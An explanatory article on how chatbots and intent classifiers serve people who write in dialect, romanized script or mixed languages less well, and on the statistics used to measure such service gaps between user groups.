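# Unequal chatbot service for people who write in dialect, romanized text or mixed languages, and how evaluations reveal it

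## Who writes in dialect, romanized or mixed language, and how chatbots read them

Chatbots often give worse service to people who write in a dialect, type their language in Latin letters, or mix two languages in one message. A bank's chatbot may answer "I did not understand" to a request that it handles immediately in standard German, and a general-purpose chatbot may give a vaguer or less accurate reply. In much of the world, these are ordinary ways of writing to friends and family, and people also use them with chatbots.

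### Dialect, romanized text and code-switching

Every language has several varieties. Schools teach one of them, the standard variety, and most published text uses it. A dialect is a non-standard variety with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, often without a fixed spelling. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) uses requests to virtual assistants in Standard German and in Bavarian, a dialect of southern Germany. "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday" is "Erinnere mich Stephanie am Dienstag anzurufen" in Standard German and "Erinner mi d Stephanie am Dienstag ozumruafa" in Bavarian. Only three words are spelled the same. The verb for "to call" changes from *anzurufen* to *ozumruafa*, and the Bavarian sentence puts an article before the name ("the Stephanie"). Dialect spelling also varies from town to town. "Today"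 is *heute* in Standard German, *hüt* in the Swiss German of Bern and *höt* in that of Lucerne.

Romanized text is a language typed in Latin letters instead of its native script, which for Hindi is Devanagari. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) shows a Hindi sentence about school closures alongside Latin versions of it. In one version, produced by a transliteration program, the words स्कूल पिछले साल ही बंद हुए ("schools closed last year alone") become "school pichhale saal hii bund hue". People spell less consistently. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a message to a maternal health service in India that reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" ("in the eighth month, what should or should not be done?"). The writer dropped a vowel from *karna* ("to do"), shortened *nahin* ("not") to *ni*, and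 spelled *kya* ("what") two ways within ten words.

The same message contains the English word "month", so it is also an example of code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one message or conversation. Some papers call this code-mixing, especially when the switch happens inside a sentence, while *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) treats the two terms as interchangeable. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). In standard Hindi this would be इस ऋण के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा?, with the Hindi word ऋण instead of "loan".

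Romanization, a change of script, and code-switching, a mix of languages, often occur together and are easy to confuse, but *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) stresses that they are distinct. A sentence from *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a paper on a large Hindi-English dataset, shows the difference. It begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("Tomorrow I have to go to the office") and continues, mostly in English, about the traffic. The English words "office" and "traffic" are written in Devanagari, while most of the Hindi is in Latin letters. A program that converted the whole sentence into one script would still have to handle two languages.

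### Why people write this way

The oldest reason for writing in romanized text is the keyboard. Early mobile phones did not properly support the Arabic script, so Arabic speakers typed in Latin letters and numerals, a system known as Arabizi. Writers approximate the sound of a word and use numerals for consonants that English and French lack, such as 7 for ح and 3 for ع (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, 2026). The word حبيبي ("my love") can become *7abibi*, *7bibi* or *7abebe*. In South Asia, too, native-script keyboards are less common than Latin ones, according to *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020). *Aksharantar* (2022) adds that many South Asians speak several languages and would have to learn several keyboard layouts.

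A lack of keyboards does not fully explain why people romanize, however. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) reports that when the developers of Google's phone keyboard offered Indian users a fully working Devanagari layout, many still strongly preferred to type Hindi in Latin letters. Keleg and colleagues found much the same among Arabic speakers, who now have Arabic keyboards on every phone. Of the 91 respondents who left comments, 13 said that Arabizi is faster to type, 11 that it saves them from changing keyboards when they mix languages, and 10 that it suits informal texting. Three said they used it out of habit and felt guilty about it.

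Schools teach the standard variety, so a person who wants to write Bavarian has to work out the spelling by ear. Other people never learned their language's native script. Eight of the Arabizi respondents mentioned Arabs, for instance in the diaspora, who cannot read Arabic letters. These people can write Arabic only in the Latin alphabet.

Identity can be a reason to write in these forms or to avoid them. Fifteen respondents worried that Arabizi erodes proficiency in Arabic and cultural identity, but some North Africans said it suits their dialects better because French loanwords fit into it more easily. In the survey *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), 70% of German dialect speakers said they value the diversity of their dialect.

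Romanized text often has no fixed spelling, so people write the same word in many ways. Benton and colleagues list four human spellings of the Hindi word संपूर्ण ("complete"): *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. An earlier study that Keleg and colleagues cite counted 69 Arabizi spellings of إن شاء الله ("God willing") in Algerian comments. When Keleg and colleagues asked people to transliterate 210 words, each word received between four and seven different spellings on average, depending on the country, but one spelling usually dominated. Conventions also differed by country, with Moroccans always writing خ as *kh* and Egyptians mostly writing it as 5. One spelling can also represent different words, as with *matar*, which can be the Arabic for "airport" or "rain".

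### How common it is

Most of the available figures come from volunteers or from a single platform, so they are rough estimates. In 2009, researchers invited all mobile phone users in Switzerland to send in copies of their text messages. Swissinfo reported that around 7,000 of the 18,000 German-language messages they received were not in dialect, so roughly three in five were. Dialect writing seems rarer in Germany, though the figures there are for people rather than messages. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* found that 66% of the 327 dialect speakers who completed its survey write their dialect at least rarely, and 53% consider it a purely spoken form.

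The share of people who code-switch is much larger than the share of messages that are code-switched. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) states that most people are multilingual and that most multilinguals code-switch. In Switzerland, almost two-thirds of people regularly use several languages in everyday life, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Multilingual Switzerland* (2025). But an automatic count of Twitter posts, cited in *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing*, found that only about 3.5% were code-switched.

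A small experiment in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) suggests that multilingual users commonly, but not always, switch languages when they talk to a chatbot. Each participant held one conversation about university and one about culture. Of the 24 who talked to a Llama model, 54% switched at least once in the university conversation and 42% in the culture conversation. Of the 18 who talked to a GPT model, 28% switched in the university conversation and 67% in the culture conversation. The groups were small and the difference between topics ran in opposite directions for the two models, so the results show little about the effect of topic or model. Romanized text can be the majority form in a real service. It made up 83% of the Hindi messages in the maternal health corpus of Khullar and colleagues.

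The Arabizi survey, which 189 people answered online between June and August 2025, gives the fullest picture of romanized writing outside India. Keleg and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, personal networks and mailing lists for researchers, so students and academics are over-represented, and they warn against reading the results as national averages. Five countries accounted for 144 of the respondents. Most of those in Egypt (22 of 33) and Algeria (13 of 21) called Arabizi useful only in limited contexts. Respondents in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia were split between that view and preferring Arabizi to the Arabic script, and four Tunisians typed Arabic only in Arabizi.

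More people said they use Arabizi less now than when they began texting than said they use it more. The fall was steepest in Egypt, where ten respondents had stopped using it, compared with one or none in each of the other countries. Yet between four and six respondents in each of those four countries reported using it much more. The sample mainly represents people aged 24 to 44, and a 2024 study that Keleg and colleagues cite found Arabizi in wide use among Egyptians aged 17 to 23. People clearly still write in Arabizi now that the phones that gave rise to it are obsolete, even if its use is shrinking in some places.

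### Intent classifiers and large language models

Two kinds of systems answer written messages, and unfamiliar spelling affects them differently. The older kind, still common in banking apps and voice assistants, is built around an intent classifier, a model that assigns each message to one of a fixed list of requests, such as "set an alarm" or "check the weather".

The classifier first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, adjusts those numbers based on the neighbouring tokens, and condenses them into a single list, called a vector, that represents the whole message. After good training, messages with the same purpose have similar vectors. The classifier then scores each intent by comparing the vector with that intent's weights. To turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, it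 raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

The developer then sets a confidence threshold. If the highest probability exceeds it, the assistant acts on that intent. If not, it gives a fallback reply such as "I did not understand". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has three intents and a threshold of 0.7. The German request about Stephanie scores 4.0 for "set a reminder", 1.0 for "set an alarm" and 0.5 for "check the weather". The reminder's probability is 0.93, so the assistant sets the reminder. If the Bavarian version lowers the first score to 1.6 and the others stay the same, the probability drops to 0.53. The reminder still ranks first, but the user gets the fallback.

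A larger shift would rank the wrong intent first, and the user would get an alarm at an odd hour with no warning of the mistake. Even after choosing the right intent, the assistant must do slot filling, which means picking out the details the request needs, here "Tuesday" and "call Stephanie".

Developers train a classifier on messages that people have labelled with the right intent. Such labelled messages are rare in dialect, so developers commonly train on the standard variety and hope the classifier also works on dialect. Blaschke and colleagues reproduced this practice by training their models on about 2,500 Standard German requests and testing them on Bavarian.

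A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no list of intents. It builds its answer one token, or piece of text, at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before adding one. This lets it respond to almost anything, but no fixed threshold triggers a fallback. Whether the model asks for clarification, guesses, or answers a slightly different question depends on its training and instructions. A company can still instruct an LLM to choose from a list. Khullar and colleagues had LLMs sort health messages into "emergency", "non-emergency" and "insufficient information", and the last label serves much the same purpose as a fallback.

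### Why unfamiliar spelling could hurt

Most current systems build their token vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o. English dominates the samples, so common English words become single tokens, while a rare string such as *ozumruafa* tends to break into fragments that mean little by themselves. Blaschke and colleagues say dialect spelling often causes these bad splits.

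Whether romanizing text raises or lowers its token count depends on the model's vocabulary. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for the same sentences across languages. GPT-4 needed 4.78 times as many for Hindi in Devanagari as for English, while GPT-4o, whose vocabulary GPT-5 shares, needed 1.57 times as many. Romanizing the text cut the count by about half or more on GPT-4 and made little difference for most languages on GPT-4o. It raises the count on vocabularies made for Indian languages. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, needed 9 to 37% more tokens for the romanized version in ten of eleven Indian languages. For another Indian model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 1.84 times as many tokens for romanized text on average, and 2.58 times for Tamil.

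Arimbur and colleagues used careful romanizations of Wikipedia sentences, and the other paper used a mechanical conversion, so neither token count includes spellings like *krna*. Token counts measure cost and how much text fits into the model at once, not the quality of an answer.

The second difficulty is that the model has not processed these fragments often enough in training to make up for the splitting. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text for training LLMs, holds about 496 million documents in German and 22 million in Hindi in Devanagari, although Hindi has several times as many speakers. Romanized Hindi is scarcer still in such collections, whose makers use a program to guess the language of each text and discard whatever it cannot identify with confidence.

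Benton and colleagues note that the best earlier programs for identifying Indian languages were right nearly 99% of the time on a benchmark of text in native scripts, but just over 80% of the time on romanized text, partly because romanized Hindi and Urdu look alike. The clean part of one large collection, MADLAD-400, has 1.2 million romanized sentences in Hindi, 5,400 in Gujarati, and none in Marathi or Urdu. Benton and colleagues have built a much better identifier by training it on artificial romanizations that imitate the varied ways people spell, which could help later collections keep more romanized text.

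Some romanized text still gets into training data, and Jayakumar and colleagues even describe an abundance of incidental romanized content there. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a given LLM has learned from it. Dialects are also scarce in training data. All the models that Blaschke and colleagues used were pretrained on German, but only one was pretrained on Bavarian and, according to the documentation, none on Swiss German.

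### Quality-of-service harm

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call it a quality-of-service harm when a model is less useful to some groups of people than to others. An assistant causes this harm if it sets reminders for speakers of Standard German but gives Bavarian speakers its fallback reply. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any record of who its users are, because the difference arises from the text alone.

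Stereotyping is a different problem, which Ziems and colleagues class as a representational harm because the model spreads a distorted or demeaning picture of a group, for example by describing dialect speakers as uneducated. They use a separate category, allocational harm, for unequal access to things such as jobs, credit and healthcare. One message can lead to more than one of these harms. Ziems and colleagues cite work in which prompts in non-standard dialects drew condescending replies, and other work in which LLMs recommended less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects. The harms still need separate tests, because an assistant could set reminders correctly from Bavarian requests while mocking the spelling, or reply politely but fail to set them.

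## How to measure a gap in service between groups of users

To check for a quality-of-service harm, a tester measures how well the system works for each group and compares the results. The difference is the service gap. The groups can be people, such as Bavarian speakers and Standard German speakers, or forms of the same message, such as a Hindi question in Devanagari and in Latin letters. Grouping by form is easier because the tester can see a message's script but not who wrote it.

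### Separate scores for each group

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of messages that the system handles correctly. One accuracy figure for all users can hide a gap. Suppose 44% of the messages to a service are in native script and 56% are romanized, and the system handles 90% of the native-script messages and 80% of the romanized ones correctly. The 56% is realistic: it is the share of romanized messages in the maternal health sample of Khullar and colleagues. Overall accuracy is then

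0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 80% = 39.6% + 44.8% = 84.4%.

A developer who tests only on native-script text will report 90%, while one who tests on the real mix will report 84.4%. The second figure is correct, but only separate scores for each script show that people who write in Latin letters get twice as many mistakes as the others.

Overall accuracy can also fall while service improves for both groups. If the developer raises accuracy to 91% for native script and 81% for romanized text, but the share of romanized messages grows to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 83%.

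Some testers also report the worst-group score, the lowest score of any group, which is 80% here. Raising native-script accuracy from 90% to 95% would lift the overall figure to 86.6% but leave the worst-group score unchanged. Developers can raise that score only by improving service for the group that scores lowest.

### Messages that get no answer

Accuracy can also mislead when a system declines to answer some messages. Suppose an assistant acts correctly on 90% of the messages it answers, for both of two groups, but gives its fallback reply to 10% of the messages from one group and 30% from the other. The share of people it serves is the share of messages it answers multiplied by its accuracy on them:

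0.90 × 90% = 81% for one group, and 0.70 × 90% = 63% for the other.

Accuracy on answered messages is the same for both groups, but the share of all messages that lead to a correct action differs by 18 points. The group with more fallbacks also gets slightly fewer wrong actions, 7% of its messages against 9%. A payment to the wrong account is worse than being asked to repeat a request, so a tester should report correct actions, wrong actions and fallbacks separately.

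LLM failures can go unnoticed in the same way. Khullar and colleagues found that models overuse "insufficient information", a label that works like a fallback, on romanized messages. Some messages are too vague to sort, so the label counts as a failure only where a human reader could tell whether the case was urgent.

Dropping failed replies from an average can change which model looks best. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, gave four LLMs 142 English questions with their answers and asked for versions in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Some replies came back empty, in English, partly in native script or stuck in a loop of repeated words. The researchers scored these replies zero and the rest from 0 to 1 with BGE-M3, a program that turns two texts into vectors and measures how similar they are.

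In Kannada, Gemini 2.5-flash had 19 such failures and averaged 0.66, behind GPT-5.5 at 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.73. Leaving the failures out would put Gemini slightly ahead, at 0.77 against 0.76 for the other two. The paper illustrates this effect with Telugu, putting Gemini's score without failures at about 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5, but its published counts give about 0.76, which is still behind. Scoring every failure as zero is strict, since a long reply with one stray Kannada letter scores the same as an empty one.

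### When some mistakes matter more

Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but in a health service some mistakes are more serious than others. For example, a system might receive 100 messages, 10 of which describe emergencies. If it recognizes 6 of the emergencies and raises false alarms on 4 of the other 90 messages, it gets 6 emergencies and 86 ordinary messages right. Its accuracy is 92%, even though it misses 4 of the 10 emergencies.

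Recall is the share of the true cases that the system finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here also 6 of 10. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. For emergencies it is 60%, and for ordinary messages about 96%. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to how many messages each class has:

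0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 95.6% = 92%.

Weighted F1 is useful when classes differ in size, but here it looks as good as accuracy does, even though the system misses four emergencies in ten. Testers therefore need to measure recall on the most important class, separately for each language variety and script. Khullar and colleagues report both weighted F1 and emergency recall, and the two can move in opposite directions. One change to the instructions raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 on romanized messages but lowered its emergency recall.

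### How many messages a group needs

Every score from a test is an estimate, and small groups give rough ones. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* messages is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The health sample contains 87 romanized Nepali messages. If a system gets 70% of them right, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 87) = 0.096,

or about 10 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%. For the 702 romanized Hindi messages in the same sample, the margin at 70% would be 3.4 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many messages.

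The margin for a gap is wider still, because both scores are uncertain. The sample has 125 Nepali messages in native script. If the system got 80% of those right and 70% of the romanized ones, the gap would be 10 points, plus or minus about 12. The data would be consistent with no gap, or with one of more than 20 points.

The worst-group score also tends to be too low when the test has few messages from each group. Suppose a system is exactly 80% accurate for each of twelve groups, and the test has 87 messages from each. By chance, some groups will score above 80% and others below, and the lowest of the twelve scores will average about 73%. A tester would be wrong to take that score as evidence of poor service to one group.

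A purely random sample of messages contains few from small groups. Khullar and colleagues avoided this with a stratified sample, drawing messages separately within each language. This gives better estimates for small languages, but the sample's overall average no longer describes the service. To get an average that does, the tester has to weight each group's score by its real share of messages, as in the 84.4% calculation.

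### The same requests in both forms

A parallel test set contains the same requests in two or more varieties, scripts or language mixes, so it makes better use of a limited number of messages. For example, a tester might send an assistant 500 requests, each once in the standard variety and once in dialect.

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard | 380 | 70 |
| Wrong in standard | 20 | 30 |

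The assistant correctly handles 450 of the 500 requests in standard form (90%) and 400 in dialect (80%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The 410 requests with the same outcome in both forms do not affect the gap. Of the other 90, the assistant handles 70 correctly only in standard form and 20 only in dialect, so the gap is (70 − 20) ÷ 500 = 10%.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, asks whether those 90 could have split so unevenly by chance. If dialect made no difference, about 45 would fall on each side. The test divides the squared difference by the total:

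(70 − 20)² ÷ (70 + 20) = 2,500 ÷ 90 = 27.8.

When there is no real difference, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value of 27.8 would arise less than once in a million tests. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls this the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data, and it works equally well for comparing one system's performance on two forms of the same requests.

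The formula is an approximation that fails when few requests change outcome. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, follows a common rule. With 25 or more such cases, it uses the formula with a small correction, which lowers 27.8 to 26.7 here. With fewer, it uses the exact probability, calculated as for a series of coin tosses. Suppose that in a pilot with 50 requests, 7 work only in the standard variety and 2 only in dialect. The gap is again 10 points, but nine fair coin tosses split 7–2 or more unevenly 18% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance.

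Pairing needs fewer messages because some requests are hard in any form. If the tester used different requests for each variety, the dialect set might contain more of the hard ones by chance, which would add to the uncertainty. Using the same requests in both forms removes this source of uncertainty. In the example, the margin of error around the 10-point gap is 3.6 points. With 500 unrelated requests in each variety, it would be 4.4 points, and reducing it to 3.6 would take about 735 in each, or 1,470 different requests instead of 500.

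The margin of error shrinks further when the two forms of a request have the same outcome more often. If 55 requests worked only in the standard variety and 5 only in dialect, the gap would still be 10 points, but the margin would fall to 2.9 points. In the simulations in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a test was also more likely to detect a difference when it had more items, when the difference was larger, and when the two sets of outcomes agreed more often.

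The drawback is that someone has to write the second version of every request. Dialect written by translators or a program may be tidier than what users type, which may make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

### Flip rate and dialect group invariance

The flip rate is the share of messages for which a system's output changes when the message is altered in a way that doesn't affect the right answer. In the example with 500 requests, the outcome changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right for 90 of them, a flip rate of 18%. This is larger than the 10-point gap because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but both count toward the flip rate. If 45 requests worked only in the standard language and 45 only in dialect, the gap would be zero, but the assistant would still be unpredictable for anyone who switches between the two.

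Researchers use "flip rate" for different kinds of change, so flip rates from different papers are often not comparable. Khullar and colleagues ran each message unchanged at five settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and counted a flip if the model did not give the same label every time. They then compared the rates for native-script and romanized text. This method measures how unstable a model's decisions are and needs no human labels, but a model that is consistently wrong has a flip rate of zero.

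Dialect group invariance, or DGI, applies the idea to dialect. Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, defined it as

DGI = texts with the same label in both dialects ÷ all texts.

Hassan and colleagues had LLMs label 5,000 tweets in African American English as positive, neutral or negative. The models also labelled versions of the same tweets that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Standard American English. A DGI of 1 means that the dialect never changes the label, and 1 − DGI is the flip rate, the share of tweets whose label changes between dialects.

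In one tweet, the writer thanked God for another morning and asked for strength because people were "irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled the original negative and the standard version positive. DGI counts this as a mismatch, whichever label is right. Because it measures only whether the labels agree, a model that called every tweet negative would get a perfect score.

Translation can also change a tweet's meaning as well as its dialect. In one of these pairs, an insult in the original became "don't be so difficult", so a model that labels the two differently may be responding to the change in meaning. Hassan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini translate the standard versions back into African American English and collected labels for those too. Their two-way DGI is the share of tweets for which all three versions get the same label. Any difference in labels lowers a model's score,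 whether dialect or translation caused it.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) proposes conditional DGI, or cDGI, to separate the two causes. It uses only tweets whose back-translation native speakers judged natural, and then only those for which the model gives the original and the back-translation the same label:

cDGI = tweets with the same label in all three versions ÷ tweets with the same label in the original and the back-translation.

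Suppose 1,000 tweets have natural back-translations, and a model gives the same label to the original and the standard version of 800 of them. DGI is then 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80. The model also gives the same label to the original and the back-translation of 850 tweets, and for 720 of those the standard version gets that label too. Two-way DGI is 720 ÷ 1,000 = 0.72, and cDGI is 720 ÷ 850 = 0.85. If translation had caused most of the mismatches, cDGI would be close to 1. In the study's test of six models, cDGI was only 0.01 to 0.09 higher than DGI, so translation explained little of the disagreement.

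The condition can miss bad translations. A translator could soften an insult in the standard version and restore it when translating back, and the tweet would still pass. The condition also removes tweets for which a model's output differs between two African American English versions, although that inconsistency can be a sign of poor service. Because the removed tweets differ by model, two models' cDGI scores come from different sets of tweets.

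Measuring whether a system's outputs agree with each other is useful when correct answers are scarce. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests covering 281 language varieties, had few human translations to grade against, so it compared a system's translation of each dialect sentence with the same system's translation of the standard version. The result shows how much the dialect changes the output, but a system that mistranslates both versions in the same way gets a perfect score.

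### Measuring how mixed a message is

Code-switched messages range from one borrowed word to a full alternation between languages, and a tester may want separate scores for light and heavy mixing. The usual measure is the code-mixing index. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) gives the original formula:

index = 100 × (1 − words in the main language ÷ words that belong to a language).

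The second count leaves out names, hashtags and other items that belong to no particular language. "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" has eight words, seven of them Hindi, so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/8) = 12.5. With two languages, the index cannot exceed 50, which it reaches when the words are evenly split. *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (2020) uses a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a score of 0.46 to a text with seven words in one language and six in another. It classes texts that score 0.4 or higher as heavily mixed.

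Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version, which adds the number of points where the language changes to the number of words outside the main language, then divides by the total number of words. The loan question changes language twice, before and after "loan", so it scores (1 + 2) ÷ 8 = 0.375, three times its score under the original formula. The paper also reports the switch-point fraction, which divides the number of changes by the number of places where a change could occur, here 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29.

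*Language Diversity* (2025), a study of African languages online, uses a third definition of the index for Yoruba and Kinyarwanda, the share of words that appear in an English dictionary. A text entirely in English scores 1 on this measure and 0 on the original one, so a reader who sees an index of 0.8 has to check the formula before concluding that the text is heavily mixed.

### Choosing the baseline

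The size of a gap depends on what the tester compares with. Faisal and colleagues use a relative gap:

relative gap = (baseline score − variety's score) ÷ baseline score.

If a chatbot succeeds on 90% of messages in the standard variety and 80% in dialect, the absolute gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 11%. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the absolute gap is still 10 points, but the relative gap is 50%. Both chatbots fail on 10 more dialect messages per hundred, but the second succeeds half as often in dialect as in the standard variety. Neither figure shows how good the service is, and a developer could close the gap by making the chatbot worse for speakers of the standard variety, so reports should always include the scores alongside the gap.

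Faisal and colleagues normally use the variety with the most data in each group of related varieties as the baseline, and this is usually a standard variety. For models they trained only on English, they also compare with English. If a system scores 95% in English, 90% in the standard variety and 80% in dialect, the dialect's relative gap is 11% against the standard variety and 16% against English. The second figure combines the drop from English to the standard variety with the drop from the standard variety to dialect.

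Code-switching tests have the same problem. Winata and colleagues compare mixed-language questions with their English originals, which cleanly measures how much worse a model does on the mixed ones. But a bilingual person may be choosing between the mixed question and one entirely in Hindi. If a model is weak in Hindi, mixing in English words might even help, and only a Hindi version of the same questions could show this.

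The standard variety does not always get the best results. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, compared written standard forms with conversational ones in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, languages in which the two differ greatly. The three multilingual speech recognition systems they tested tended to do better on conversational speech, which makes the gap negative when the standard form is the baseline. For machine translation, they used the best-scoring dialect as the baseline, so the gap could never be negative.

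The comparison works only if the test sets are similar, whatever the baseline. In *DIALECTBENCH*, the best sentiment F1 score is 94.6 for Tunisian Arabic and 58.9 for South Levantine Arabic. But Faisal and colleagues took the data for the nine Arabic varieties from eight separate collections, so the difference may be due to harder texts or less careful labels as much as to dialect.

### Labels of unequal quality

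Human labels can also be less accurate for some language varieties than for others. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of native-script examples and 15% of romanized ones, because the romanized spelling confuses them. A perfect system would then score 95% and 85%, and the 10-point gap would come entirely from labeling errors.

The usual way to check labels is to have two people label the same messages. Khullar and colleagues did this for 200 messages, and the annotators agreed on 87.9% of native-script messages and 87.1% of romanized ones, which gives no sign that romanized labels were worse overall. Agreement varied widely by language. For Telugu it was 94% in native script and 76% in romanized text, while for Kannada it was 82% and 100%. Each of these per-language figures is based on 16 or 17 messages, so one disagreement changes it by about six points.

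Researchers often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa was 0.74 for the 200 health messages. When nearly all messages have the same label, the agreement expected by chance is very high, so kappa can be low even if annotators almost always agree. For this reason, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses a different statistic for its checks by native speakers.

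Labelling seems to get harder as text mixes languages more heavily. In the benchmark by Das and colleagues, four bilingual annotators rated how natural romanized, code-switched instructions sounded. Their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.615, and it generally fell as the proportion of English rose. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, so annotators may agree more on more factual tasks.

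### Automatic graders that misread dialect

Testers often use programs or other LLMs to grade a chatbot's free-form replies, because the replies have no single correct wording and human graders are expensive. If the grader is less accurate in one language variety, it can create a gap in the scores or hide a real one. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in both the standard variety and a dialect, but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers in the standard variety and 10% in the dialect. The scores will be 88.2% and 81%, a gap of about 7 points caused entirely by the grader.

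The crudest grader checks whether the reply matches an expected answer exactly. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), a test of questions about images, used an LLM to recheck answers that had failed an exact match. This raised scores by about 4% in English and 12% in Hindi. Many Hindi answers had been correct but worded or formatted differently, so exact matching alone would have exaggerated the gap.

Similarity scores can also overrate bad replies. Sharma and colleagues used BGE-M3 to compare each romanized reply with the English original. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English text unchanged instead of following the instructions. In the Telugu test, these replies had a perfect similarity of 1.0, while the model's replies in real romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. The study had a rule that scored failures as zero, without which the unchanged English replies would have received the highest scores.

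Native speakers of the three languages also rated 72 of the replies on a 12-point scale. They gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.3, though the two had almost the same BGE-M3 scores across the full set. The size of the difference in ratings is uncertain because the 72 replies were chosen to include many suspected failures and only one person rated each language. An LLM's scores for the same replies differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points on average. It gave one Gemini reply 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3.

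LLM graders can penalize informal writing even in English. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marking mathematics, programming and essay answers took the most marks off for informal language, even when instructed not to. The paper hypothesizes that models associate informal writing with low quality because they learned mainly from formal text.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how surface changes to a text affect LLM graders. They asked four LLMs whether each of 3,822 passages favoured one of two people or neither, then asked again after adding typos and informal spellings and removing punctuation. With all three changes combined at a realistic level, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) changed 12.3% of its verdicts, while GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-12B (both 2026) changed 2.1% and 1.8%. Adding particles from other varieties of English,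 such as "lah" and "yaar", had about the same effect as adding internet slang.

Typos alone led Llama, the older model, to change 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. A study using Llama to measure bias in informal text would therefore find bias that the model did not flag in the clean version. GPT-5.4's changes were roughly balanced between the two directions. Ryu and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier verdicts, so the test measures stability, not accuracy. The noise they added also left grammar unchanged, whereas real dialects can differ in grammar.

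Similar problems can enter a chatbot during training. A reward model scores candidate replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce the preferred kind. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents cases in which reward models reversed their ranking of two replies when the text was in African American Language instead of mainstream English.

In languages with little training data, how well LLM graders agree with people depends on what they have to judge. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared LLM graders with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was moderate for grammar (0.46, where 1 is perfect), weaker for coherence (0.33), and too weak to distinguish from chance for whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings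 and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, describes work in which LLMs agreed with people fairly well on which of two replies was better, but less well when scoring each reply, especially in Bengali and Odia.

Other recent studies are more encouraging. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of translations with human ratings in four Arabic dialects, and the average difference was mostly below one point. The LLM's ratings were least reliable for the weakest of the three translation models, where the difference was larger.

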